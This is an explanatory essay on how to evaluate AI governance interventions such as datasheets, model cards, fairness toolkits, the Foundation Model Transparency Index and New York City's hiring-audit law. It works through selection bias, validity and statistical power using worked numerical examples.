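# Causal and descriptive evaluation of AI governance interventions: when randomised or quasi-experimental studies are feasible

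## What descriptive and causal evaluations each ask

AI governance interventions are tools, rules and procedures intended to change how AI systems are developed, released or used. They range from checklists and documentation templates for engineers to company ethics codes, outside audits and laws. Most published evaluations of them are descriptive, meaning they report what people do with an intervention and how they experience it. A causal evaluation estimates how much an intervention changes an outcome, which requires judging what would have happened without it. Researchers in medicine and education have argued about how to do this for decades, while researchers in AI governance started recently.

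The first example is a template for documenting training datasets. Machine-learning models learn from large collections of examples, which engineers often take from somebody else who assembled them for another purpose. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like the one that lists an electronic component's operating characteristics and recommended uses. The template groups its questions by stage, covering why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is suited to, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. The questions include whether the people in the data consented and whether anyone has analysed how the dataset might affect them.

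Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets for two groups. Answering the questions was meant to make dataset creators reflect on their choices early enough to change them. Users would learn enough from the answers to choose a suitable dataset and avoid misusing it.

### Three questions about one template

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, use three categories from the literature on programme evaluation. Descriptive evaluations describe the existing situation, normative evaluations compare what people do with what they should be doing, and causal evaluations estimate an intervention's effect on behaviour or outcomes.

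The descriptive questions about datasheets are how many teams fill them in, which questions they skip and who opens the completed datasheets. The normative question is whether teams use datasheets as their designers intended. Gebru and colleagues want creators to read all the questions before collecting any data and to answer them as the work proceeds, so a team that fills in the form just before release has produced a datasheet without following the procedure. The causal question is whether a team with the template builds something different from what the same team would have built without it.

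Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, illustrate what descriptive and normative studies deliver. They took 25 popular datasets from each of four public repositories and scored each dataset's web page for the presence or absence of facts that, on their reading of the literature, documentation should always contain. Of the 100 pages, 95 described tasks for which people had already used the dataset and 62 recommended uses, but only two named uses to avoid. Three mentioned possible offensive content or bias. None contained an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people in it. These counts are descriptive, but they become normative once the list of facts serves as a standard.

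Descriptive findings like these can easily lead to causal claims. Rondina and colleagues found that certain facts appeared on almost every page in repositories whose page layout has a field for them, and were missing in repositories without one. For example, 23 of the 25 Hugging Face pages and all 25 UC Irvine pages linked to papers or systems that used the dataset, while none of the Kaggle or OpenML pages did. The researchers infer that repository hosts could prompt better documentation. This is probably right, since the mechanism is so direct, but it is a claim about what would happen if a host changed its form, and the four repositories also differ in their contributors, their age and the kinds of data they hold.

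### The theory of change behind a datasheet

Before testing whether a datasheet works, evaluators need to state how it is supposed to work. They call this a theory of change, the chain of steps by which an intervention should produce its final effect. Berman and colleagues write one for a dataset-documentation protocol. If creators record a dataset's relevant characteristics, and practitioners review that record before deciding to use the dataset, then practitioners will train models only on datasets that suit the task. The hoped-for next step is a reduction in harm, and an evaluation needs a separate measure for each step.

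| Step | A possible measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Creators record the right facts | Share of questions answered; share of answers that an independent check of the data confirms | A complete page can still omit the one fact that matters |
| Later users read them | Share of prospective users who open the document; whether they can name its main restriction | Reading may come after the decision |
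| Unsuitable datasets go unused | Share of projects that reject or replace a dataset which outside reviewers judged unsuitable | Some teams would have rejected it anyway |
| Fewer people suffer harm | Confirmed incidents per released system | Incidents are rare, slow to surface and unevenly reported |

The completeness score of Rondina and colleagues belongs to the first row. It measures only whether information is present, which they treat as something to establish before checking correctness. A small experiment by Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, covers the second and third rows. Boyd gave 23 machine-learning engineers a set of face photographs, mostly of white men, and a request from a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to recognise repeat thieves. Eleven of the engineers, chosen at random, also received a datasheet, and ten opened it. All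 four engineers who suggested replacing the dataset had received the datasheet.

An effect can shrink quickly along a chain of steps. Suppose that creators record a dataset's crucial limitation half the time, that half of later users read it, and that half of those who read it act on it. The template then changes the decision in one case out of eight, even though no single step looks like a failure. A study that measured only the final outcome would probably find no effect, and could not show which step was weakest.

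The chain also helps an evaluator look for confounders, which are factors that affect both who receives an intervention and the outcome. Berman and colleagues point to the expertise of the people who fill in the form, which shapes what they think worth recording. They also point to the availability of alternative datasets, since a team with no other data to train on may read the warning and use the dataset anyway. They add that the field has no agreed set of measures for steps like these and warn against settling on a single measure. Critics of education research have similarly objected to relying on test scores, which may end up measuring skill at taking tests.

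### Causal effects and the problem of selection

The causal question has an exact form. Let Y be the number of incidents a team has in a year, where an incident is, say, a released model that fails badly for some group of users because of a flaw in its training data. Write Y(1) for the number the team would have if it used the template that year, and Y(0) for the number it would have if it did not. These are the team's two potential outcomes, and the causal effect of the template on that team is

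Y(1) − Y(0).

A team that would have three incidents with the template and five without it has an effect of −2.

Nobody can observe this difference, because in any given year the team works either with the template or without it, which leaves one of the two numbers counterfactual. Trying the template one year and dropping it the next does not help much, because by then the team has new staff and new products and still remembers what it learned from the template. The OECD working paper *Unleashing the policy potential of rigorous impact evaluation and randomised trials* (Jacobzone, Bowers and colleagues, 2025) accordingly defines impact evaluation as quantifying a programme's impact by exploring what would have happened in its absence. In practice, evaluators estimate an average effect over many teams, using one group's outcomes to stand in for what the other group's would have been, which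 requires the two groups to be alike.

Teams that adopt an intervention often differ from those that don't. Suppose there are 100 teams and a template that has no effect, so that Y(1) = Y(0) for every team. Fifty teams are careful and have 2 incidents each, while the other fifty are hurried and have 6 each. Management lets teams choose whether to use the template, and 40 of the careful teams adopt it, compared with only 10 of the hurried teams.

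| Group | Careful teams (2 incidents each) | Hurried teams (6 incidents each) | Average incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the template | 40 | 10 | 2.8 |
| Did not choose it | 10 | 40 | 5.2 |
| Assigned the template by lot (on average) | 25 | 25 | 4.0 |
| Assigned no template by lot (on average) | 25 | 25 | 4.0 |

The adopters' average is (40 × 2 + 10 × 6) / 50 = 2.8, and the non-adopters' is (10 × 2 + 40 × 6) / 50 = 5.2. An evaluator who compared the two would report that teams with the template have 46% fewer incidents. The arithmetic would be correct and the template would still be useless. In general, the gap between adopters and non-adopters is the sum of two parts:

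observed gap = average effect on adopters + (average Y(0) of adopters − average Y(0) of non-adopters).

The part in brackets is selection bias, the difference that would have existed between the groups without any template. Here the effect is 0 and the bias is 2.8 − 5.2 = −2.4, which is the whole gap. The bias can hide harm. If the template distracted people enough to cause one extra incident per team, adopters would average 3.8 incidents and still look better than the non-adopters at 5.2. Selection can also make a useful template look harmful, for example when a company imposes it only on its most troubled teams.

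Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed all 7,433 dataset documentation pages on Hugging Face, a large platform for sharing models and data. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Good documentation may attract users, but it is equally plausible that popular datasets give their maintainers a reason to write documentation, or that well-staffed laboratories produce both better data and better documentation.

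If a lottery instead decides which 50 teams get the template, careful teams are as likely to be chosen as hurried ones. On average, each group then contains 25 of each kind and has 4.0 incidents per team, so the gap is correctly zero. Most single draws will split the teams less evenly. If 27 careful teams were in the template group, for example, the averages would be 3.84 and 4.16, a gap of −0.32 due to chance. But we can calculate how large such gaps are likely to be. In this example, about 95% of draws give a gap of less than 0.8 in either direction, and a draw as lopsided as the voluntary split, with 40 careful teams in the template group, would occur about once in a billion draws.

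The lottery also works when the evaluator doesn't know which teams are careful, which matters because companies seldom record this. If the company had recorded it, the evaluator could have compared careful adopters with careful non-adopters and found 2 incidents in each group, without needing a lottery.

### Randomised trials and quasi-experiments

A randomised trial assigns the intervention by chance, so the treatment and control groups tend to resemble each other both in traits the researcher can see, such as team size, and in traits the researcher cannot, such as motivation. The unit assigned can be a person, a team, a business or a whole region, and assigning teams changes the calculation of how many units the trial needs. Jacobzone and colleagues note that a trial must generally be in place before the programme starts, because the evaluator has to control who gets it. Everyone can still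 receive the intervention eventually. For example, a company with enough trainers to introduce the template to ten teams each quarter could draw lots for the order and use the teams still waiting as the control group.

A quasi-experiment uses a comparison that arose without the researcher assigning anyone at random. Sometimes a threshold creates the comparison. Jacobzone and colleagues cite a study by Hansen of drivers in Washington state, where the law punishes drivers with a blood alcohol level above 0.08. Drivers just over the limit closely resemble drivers just under it, but only those over it are punished, and they were substantially less likely to drive drunk again. A company rule that required datasheets only for datasets above a certain number of records would create a similar threshold, provided that teams did not trim their data to stay below it. In other cases a rule applies in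 one region and not another, and the researcher compares how outcomes changed in each, a method known as difference-in-differences. Quasi-experiments can begin after the intervention if the data exist, but they rely on an assumption that the data cannot fully confirm. A researcher who simply matches adopters to similar-looking non-adopters must assume that nothing unrecorded affects both adoption and outcome, and that assumption fails in the example of the careful teams.

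### Four kinds of validity

Randomisation addresses selection bias, but a trial can still go wrong in many other ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) groups these problems under four headings from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell. The guidelines cover trials that give people access to an AI system and measure their performance, but the headings apply equally well to trials of governance tools.

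Internal validity concerns whether the intervention, and nothing else, produced the difference between the groups. Suppose a company randomly assigns the template to half its teams, and an engineer on one of them shares it with a control team. The control group now includes a team with the template, so the measured difference shrinks. The result would also be biased if overworked teams dropped out of the template group but stayed in the control group, because the remaining groups would differ in workload as well as in access to the template.

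External validity is the extent to which a result holds beyond the setting studied. A trial among volunteers at a large technology firm with a dedicated ethics staff gives little evidence about a ten-person start-up. Berman and colleagues point out that evaluators who recruit participants through their own contacts tend to get people who already care about responsible AI, and so overestimate what a tool will do for everyone else.

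A measure can also fail to capture what it stands for, which is a problem of construct validity. If a trial counts the incidents teams report, engineers using a good template might learn to spot failures they used to miss, and reported incidents would rise while actual harm fell. Completeness scores can mislead too. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating the writing of datasheets because the value for creators lies in the reflection, yet a machine-written datasheet could score as fully complete without any reflection. In Boyd's experiment, the main measure was whether engineers raised an ethical issue unprompted while thinking aloud, but every engineer without a datasheet named at least one issue once the interview questions began. Boyd acknowledges that the datasheet may have changed what engineers considered relevant to mention without changing what they noticed.

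Statistical conclusion validity is the extent to which the data support the claimed effect. In Boyd's experiment, 7 of the 11 engineers with a datasheet (64%) raised an issue unprompted, compared with 4 of the 12 without one (33%). The difference looks large and is encouraging, but it could be due to chance. If the datasheet had no effect and the same eleven engineers would have raised an issue anyway, random assignment would still have put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. That is far above the 0.5% threshold that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new causal claims.

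These demands conflict. Berman and colleagues compare two studies of a documentation protocol. In the first, participants work through a prepared dataset in a laboratory, with random assignment and structured prompts. This design allows clean causal inference, but only about a narrow and artificial setting. In the second, researchers follow everyday use across many teams and sites for a long period. That is the setting people care about, though it has many confounders. A randomised trial in working teams would combine some of the strengths of both, but few evaluators of AI tools have had the resources to run one.

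### Efficacy and effectiveness

Medicine has a pair of words for the gap between the laboratory and the workplace. Haynes (1999), in *Can it work?*, credits the distinction to the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane. Efficacy is the extent to which a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances, and effectiveness is the extent to which it does so in ordinary practice: can it work, and does it work in use? (Cochrane's further question, whether the benefit justifies the resources, only makes sense once there is a benefit.)

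Usability is a separate question, and Berman and colleagues' review of 37 publications found that it has received most of the effort so far. A laboratory session is a reasonable test of whether an engineer can use a tool, since the screen and the task resemble those at work. It is a much weaker test of whether the tool will change a product, because an engineer who finds a datasheet easy to write in a study may have a manager who won't allow time for it at work.

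Boyd's experiment is closer to a test of efficacy than of effectiveness. Each engineer worked alone for about 25 minutes, with no deadline and no colleagues to persuade. More important, Boyd wrote the datasheet, which stated openly that the photographs came from a source whose users were mostly white and male. This guaranteed the first step of the theory of change. Such a warning was almost never present on the public pages that Rondina and colleagues examined. So even if the benefit Boyd observed is real, it is a benefit of receiving a good datasheet, which is a different intervention from giving teams a blank template.

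Nilsen, Kirk and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tempering implementation optimism* why health care interventions tend to have smaller effects in routine practice than in trials. Efficacy studies select motivated participants, and researchers closely monitor whether everyone follows the protocol. In ordinary practice, people are short of time, less well trained and busy with other things. Nilsen and colleagues extend the argument to interventions aimed at teams and organisations, a category that includes most governance tools. A tool that succeeds with outside facilitators and dedicated funding may do little once both are gone. Even trials in realistic settings often bring extra training and monitoring, and people may behave differently because they know they are being studied.

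The order of the studies also matters. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* draws this lesson from a 1986 paper by Brian Flay on health promotion. Efficacy is necessary for effectiveness but does not guarantee it, so if a trial in ordinary conditions finds no effect and no efficacy trial came first, the result is ambiguous. If a hundred teams received the datasheet template and had as many incidents as a hundred teams without it, datasheets might not influence the people who read them, which would be grounds for abandoning the template. Equally, hardly anyone might have filled them in, which would be grounds for giving teams the time to do so. An earlier efficacy trial, larger than Boyd's, would help to distinguish these explanations, as would a record of how many datasheets the teams completed and how many anyone opened.

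## Observing how governance tools and rules are used

Descriptive evaluations can establish, often at low cost, whether people use a governance tool at all. They also show how people use and misuse it, which helps a later experimenter decide what to measure.

### How evaluators have tested responsible-AI tools

Responsible-AI tools are governance interventions for practitioners, such as checklists, documentation templates and software for testing whether a model is fair. In late 2022 Berman and colleagues searched earlier reviews and a large library of computing research and found 243 tools. They excluded 98, mostly because the tools were too abstract to use directly (a list of principles, for example) or too narrow (a single formula for fairness). From the remaining 145 they selected 27 that differed widely in type, maker and stage of development, and analysed 37 publications about them.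 Companies had created 15 of the 27. The table shows how many publications used each method, and some used several.

| Method | Publications |
|---|---|
| Workshop | 9 |
| Worked example | 7 |
| Survey after another activity | 7 |
| Illustrative case study | 4 |
| Think-aloud interviews | 3 |
| Standalone survey | 3 |
| The developers' own experience of the tool | 3 |
| Contextual inquiry (observing and questioning people as they work) | 2 |
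| Focus group | 2 |
| Interviews of unspecified type | 2 |

The classification has no row for experiments, although evaluators can combine some of these methods with random assignment. Boyd, for example, randomly assigned engineers to think aloud with or without a datasheet. Several of the methods hardly test the tool. A worked example shows what the tool produces when someone who understands it applies it to a convenient problem, and developers who report on their own experience have good reason to like what they built.

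Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness, and all four evaluated their tools at least partly through workshops. One evaluated a teaching guide in a classroom, another evaluated a workshop guide over a series of pilots, and both reported "initial effectiveness". A third attributed its guide's impact on society to how effectively the guide helped people explore ethical questions. The fourth cautioned that the usual user-focused metrics capture only part of what makes a project succeed. As Berman and colleagues describe them, none of the four estimated how much a tool changed the AI system its users were building.

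Most evaluations studied one person working alone with the tool. One tried to represent a team by telling each participant to act as its decision-maker and giving them an analysis supposedly written by a colleague, but nobody could disagree with the participant or use seniority to overrule them. Evaluators also reused the same few public datasets. Five publications used US census records on income, and four used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Practitioners who have studied algorithmic fairness probably already know the flaws in both. In four publications, the researchers recruited only within the large technology firm that employed them, and in four they focused on computer science students.

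Many of these tools are meant to interrupt ordinary work, yet evaluators often judge them by how smoothly they fit into it. By that standard, a checklist that engineers finish in two minutes without discussion would rate well, even though it barely interrupts their work.

Berman and colleagues chose their 27 tools for variety, so four out of 37 is not an estimate for the whole field, and companies may run evaluations that they never publish. However, a newer and larger review found a similar pattern. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) examined 161 empirical studies that appeared up to August 2025. They asked the broader question of how people in industry do this work, with or without a particular tool. Interviews featured in 106 of the studies, surveys in 28, workshops in 26, contextual inquiry in three and controlled experiments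 in two. Lack of interest in the subject does not explain the scarcity of experiments, since the number of papers per year rose from two in 2019 to 49 in 2024. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025), a systematic review of governance tools, also notes that the field lacks empirically proven methods.

### What interviews reveal about fairness toolkits

Fairness toolkits are software packages, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, that measure whether a model treats groups of people differently and offer ways to correct it. According to Deng and colleagues, few practitioners in studies before 2022 knew these packages, while many in studies since 2023 use them at work. Interviews have been a good way to find out what goes wrong after adoption, which is only the first step in the theory of change.

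In an earlier study led by Deng, *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022), practitioners thought aloud as they tried two toolkits for the first time. Some assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute and tried to remove bias by deleting it from the data. This seldom works, because a model can infer sex from other columns, such as occupation. If the team deletes the column everywhere, it also can no longer check whether the model treats women and men differently.

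Deng and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Balayn and others, in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to justify the model. This is easy to do because reasonable metrics can disagree. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, 50 of the men and 25 of the women are qualified, and a model selects exactly those 75 people. Equal opportunity, which compares selection rates among qualified applicants, shows no disparity because every qualified person was selected. Disparate impact compares overall selection rates, and the rate for women (25%) is half the rate for men (50%). A team could truthfully report only the equal opportunity result.

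A trial that recorded only whether teams ran the toolkit would count both of these misuses as successes. The interviews suggest better measures, such as whether a team chose its metric before seeing the results, and whether an outside tester finds a smaller disparity in the released model. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible-AI work lower priority than other development work, so an evaluator should also record whether the toolkit's results reached anyone with authority to delay a release.

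Interviews are much weaker evidence about trends. Studies from different years recruit different people, and those who agree to talk about fairness in 2025 may always have differed from the engineers interviewed in 2019. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they perceived a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. But laws, company policies and public debate all changed in those three years, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of any one of them. Practitioners can also misjudge how a tool affects their own work.

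### Counting and reading model cards

Documents provide a record that does not depend on anyone's memory. A model card, for example, is a short document that describes what a trained model is for, how its makers trained and tested it, and where it fails. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) took a census of the model cards on Hugging Face. On 1 October 2022, 32,111 of the platform's 74,970 model repositories had a card. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

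| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models with cards |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47.0% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67.0% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9.0% |

Developers mostly document how they built the model, which they already know and which casts no doubt on the product. They record weaknesses much less often. Among the cards with a limitations section, 30.1% discuss limitations of the data, or about 5% of all cards.

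The environmental figure is a warning about what such counts measure. Of the 639 cards with that section, 542 contain text that matches the template of an automated model-building program. Only 97 cards, or 0.3% of the total, appear to include an environmental section that a person wrote. Liang and colleagues welcome the automation because it may raise awareness of emissions, and the numbers may be perfectly accurate. But a software default prompts no reflection, which was Gebru and colleagues' reason for opposing automated datasheets. (If the purpose of a card is only to inform users, the default may work very well.)

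The share of cards with an evaluation or limitations section was falling at the time of the census. The number of repositories was doubling every 22 weeks, so newcomers who wrote brief cards could have lowered the share even if established developers had changed nothing. The decline therefore doesn't show that developers were becoming careless. This growth also made the census out of date quickly. By March 2023 the platform held 145,306 repositories, almost half of them created after the census.

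Keyword searches can show whether a section exists but not whether it is any good, so *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) also reports a manual review of a smaller sample, including 50 cards for popular Hugging Face models, scored against the original proposal for model cards. Most teams that had adopted the label still failed to provide meaningful and comprehensive documentation. They gave especially little information about how they had collected the data and what they had done about ethical risks. The researchers therefore built a program that prompts data scientists for this information while they are still developing the model. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, data scientists who had the program considered ethical concerns more deliberately. The descriptive work located the step that needed a different intervention, which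 a trial of blank templates could not have done.

### Scoring the same developers year after year

Researchers sometimes repeat a count in the hope of seeing whether governance is improving. The best-known attempt is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers score the developers of large general-purpose AI models on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose, such as the sources of their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third edition and compares it with the previous two.

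| Edition | Average score | Companies | Source of the information | Indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 37 | 10 | Researchers searched public material | Original 100 |
| May 2024 | 58 | 14 | Companies submitted reports | Original 100 |
| December 2025 | 40.69 | 13 | 7 companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other 6 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

Measured transparency rose sharply and then collapsed, but much of the rise came from a change in how the researchers gathered information. In 2024 they asked companies to fill in a report covering every indicator, and companies used it to publish new information on 16.6 indicators on average. The Index probably did cause some disclosure, since the companies wrote these reports for it. That is a narrower effect than making companies more open in general, and the next edition gives reason to doubt that they kept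 up the habit.

The fall has even more possible explanations. Wan and colleagues made some indicators stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by stating that its language model was capable of "text generation", but it must now list the capabilities it specifically optimised. A company that published the same information in both years could therefore lose points. The set of companies also changed, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI included for the first time.

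The method of gathering information also affects the scores. For the six companies that submitted nothing, the researchers searched public material and had an AI agent do the same. On average, the agent found information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on eight. The 2025 reports combined both searches, but the 2023 edition had no agent, so some of its low scores may reflect documents that nobody found. All 13 companies could then dispute their initial scores, which raised the average by 9.71 points. A company with staff time to dispute its scores can therefore score higher than an equally open company without it.

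Changes in which companies were scored cannot explain the whole decline, because several companies that appeared in both of the last two editions lost points, from 2 at Amazon to 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral. The strongest evidence of decline comes from what individual companies disclosed. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, which no change in scoring rules can explain. Wan and colleagues could have measured the trend better by also scoring every company on the old indicators, though that would have taken considerable extra work.

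Even a perfectly measured trend would not show what caused it. Between 2024 and 2025, competition intensified, lawsuits over training data advanced and several governments passed disclosure rules, any of which could have led companies to disclose more or less. Comparing companies within one edition introduces selection bias. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI score slightly higher than non-signatories, but a company that already discloses what the code requires has less to change and so may be more likely to sign.

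### Checking compliance with New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City became the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have the tool independently audited every year for racial and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. The law sets no limit on how biased the tool may be. It relies on job seekers to avoid employers with poor results, and on employers and software vendors to choose fairer tools to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits.

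For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for audit reports and notices in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a dedicated applicant might. They found 18 audit reports (5% of employers) and 13 notices (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, they found 14 reports and 12 notices.

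The 95% of employers for which the researchers found no audit did not necessarily break the law. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this definition. An employer with no visible audit may have no such tool, may have classified its tool as exempt, may have hidden the report in an obscure part of its website, or may be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can confirm compliance but not non-compliance. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

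The audits that employers did publish are a poor guide to hiring tools in general. Their main statistic is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed in a separate study by the same research group believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The published audits are therefore also selected by outcome. If more employers learned to withhold bad results, the published ratios would improve without any change in the tools.

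In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller concluded that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had been "ineffective" in enforcing the law, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary. The summary cites faulty handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, reports that the state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and identified 17 potential violations that the city had missed, while the city had found one. The department agreed to most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

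The gap between one and 17 matters for evaluating the law with official records. The number of violations an agency finds depends on how many employers break the rules and on how hard the agency looks. If the department now searches more diligently, recorded violations could rise even as employers' behaviour improves.

### How low compliance limits the possible effect

A descriptive study cannot estimate the effect of a law, but it can sometimes put a ceiling on it. If an intervention works only through the people who comply, then

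size of the average effect ≤ share who comply × largest possible effect on a complier.

Suppose that employers' hiring tools select men 10 percentage points more often than women, and that publishing an audit leads an employer to eliminate this gap completely, which is far more than anyone should expect. If 5% of employers publish an audit, the average gap across all employers shrinks by at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 percentage points. Researchers can therefore conclude without a control group that a large direct effect is implausible. The sample size needed for a causal study grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a difference of 0.5 points takes about 400 times as many observations as detecting one of 10 points. It would usually be wiser to find out first why so few employers comply.

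The ceiling is useful only if it is calculated from the right share. Fewer than half of the models on Hugging Face had a card in 2022, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The share of downloads is the relevant figure for the effect of cards on users. Similarly, the 18 New York employers with audit reports might receive far more than 5% of job applications. The share also depends on the choice of population. If only a tenth of the 391 employers used tools that the law covers, nearly half of the covered employers complied. The average effect across all employers would still be small, but the law could be making a real difference to applicants who face these tools.

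A more serious difficulty is that rules also change the behaviour of people who never appear to comply. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs based in New York, to comply with the law. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) likewise describes employers that avoided the tools even though the city was not enforcing the law. Other employers may have kept the software but given it less weight in their decisions, until they could argue that the law no longer covered them. An employer that received a damning audit could have replaced the tool and published nothing. In a search of websites, all of these employers would appear unaffected by the law.

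Most employers lease their hiring software, and a vendor that corrects a fault because one New York customer paid for an audit may correct it for every customer, including those in other cities. Any of these indirect effects could be large, and nobody knows whether they reduce discrimination overall. For example, an employer that abandons its software eliminates algorithmic bias by definition, but the human reviewers who replace it may be more or less fair.

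So the 5% figure is good evidence against a large effect through published audits, but little evidence about the effect of the law as a whole. To learn more about the overall effect, an evaluator would have to ask employers, including those that consider themselves exempt, which tools they used before and after July 2023 and how much weight they gave them.

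## Randomised experiments with individual practitioners

Researchers can easily randomise which engineers read a code of ethics or receive a warning about their data, though they can seldom randomise which employers a law covers. Such an experiment avoids selection bias and may cost only a few thousand dollars. The usual weakness is the outcome measure, because most of these experiments record what participants say they would do and very few examine an AI system that the participants built.

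### A code of ethics and eleven dilemmas

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has had a code of ethics for software development since 1972 and describes it as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects the decisions of 63 software-engineering students and 105 professional developers.

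Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen group, 49 of the professionals and 29 of the students, that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture. They showed this group a short version of the code and linked to the full text. The other 56 professionals and 34 students read only that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. For each of 11 vignettes, or short descriptions of a dilemma, everyone then chose one of two actions or said they were unsure. Most vignettes came from questions programmers had posted on an online forum. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software made cars pollute less whenever it detected an emissions test.

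On that vignette, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code (43%) said they would write the test-evading software, as did 21 of the 56 who did not see it (38%). McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any vignette among students or professionals.

They reported "no observed effect", which is a weaker claim than "no effect". For the Volkswagen vignette, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of 13 percentage points to an increase of 24, so the data are compatible with a code that prevents a good deal of cheating or one that encourages it.

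The minimum detectable effect gives a general measure of this imprecision. It is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would detect with a stated probability, usually 80%. For a yes-or-no outcome it is roughly

2.8 × √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)],

where p is the share who would say yes without the intervention and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, from the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, from the 80% probability of detection. With 49 and 56 professionals and p near 50%, the result is 27 percentage points. For the students it is 35. If the code had changed the answer of one professional in five, the experiment would have missed it nearly half the time.

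| People in each group | Approximate minimum detectable effect, if p is 50% |
|---|---|
| 12 | 57 points |
| 30 | 36 points |
| 50 | 28 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 250 | 13 points |
| 400 | 10 points |
| 1,600 | 5 points |

Testing 11 vignettes makes effects even harder to detect. If the code did nothing and the tests were independent, a 5% threshold on each would produce at least one false positive 43% of the time. McNamara and colleagues therefore applied a correction that requires stronger evidence from each test. Among professionals, the experiment could then reliably detect an effect confined to one vignette only if it were about 36 points or larger.

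One result shows why the correction matters. In a vignette about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose a particular action, compared with 50% of the control group. For a single comparison, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2.5% of the time. But this was the largest of 11 gaps, and there was almost no gap among students given the same vignette (45% and 47%). The professionals' result was probably due to chance, though a larger experiment might have confirmed an effect.

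The researchers could also have learned more from the same people by deciding in advance which action the code favours in each dilemma, then counting how many favoured actions each person chose. Averaging over 11 answers removes much of the noise. If each person's answers to different dilemmas were only weakly correlated, at 0.1, the experiment could have detected an average shift of about 12 points among professionals. A code that helped with only one dilemma would be harder to detect this way. Recruiting more participants would also have helped, at a modest cost. McNamara and colleagues paid a survey company $4,000 to recruit the professionals, or about $38 each, so two groups of 400 would have cost roughly $30,000.

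### What the control group read

The control group in this experiment was an active control, meaning that it received an alternative to the intervention instead of nothing. The experiment therefore estimates the intervention's effect relative to that alternative. Suppose that 50% of developers would refuse to write the test-evading software if nobody mentioned ethics, 65% would refuse after reading that the company has strong ethical standards, and 68% would refuse after reading the ACM code. The experiment would then estimate an effect of 3 percentage points, even though the code's effect compared with no mention of ethics is 18 points.

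Both figures are correct. The 3 would be useful to a company that already advertises its values, and the 18 to one that has never discussed ethics with its engineers. McNamara and colleagues could have estimated both by adding a third group that read a neutral description of the company, but that would have made each group smaller. Their choice also has an advantage, because people who see a code of ethics in a study can guess what the researchers hope to find, and here the control group could guess it too.

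Participants who do not read the code also reduce its measured effect. McNamara and colleagues tracked the students' visits to the page with the full text, and excluding the two who had barely looked at it did not change the result. They did not track the professionals, for privacy reasons, and some of the professionals may have read only the short version.

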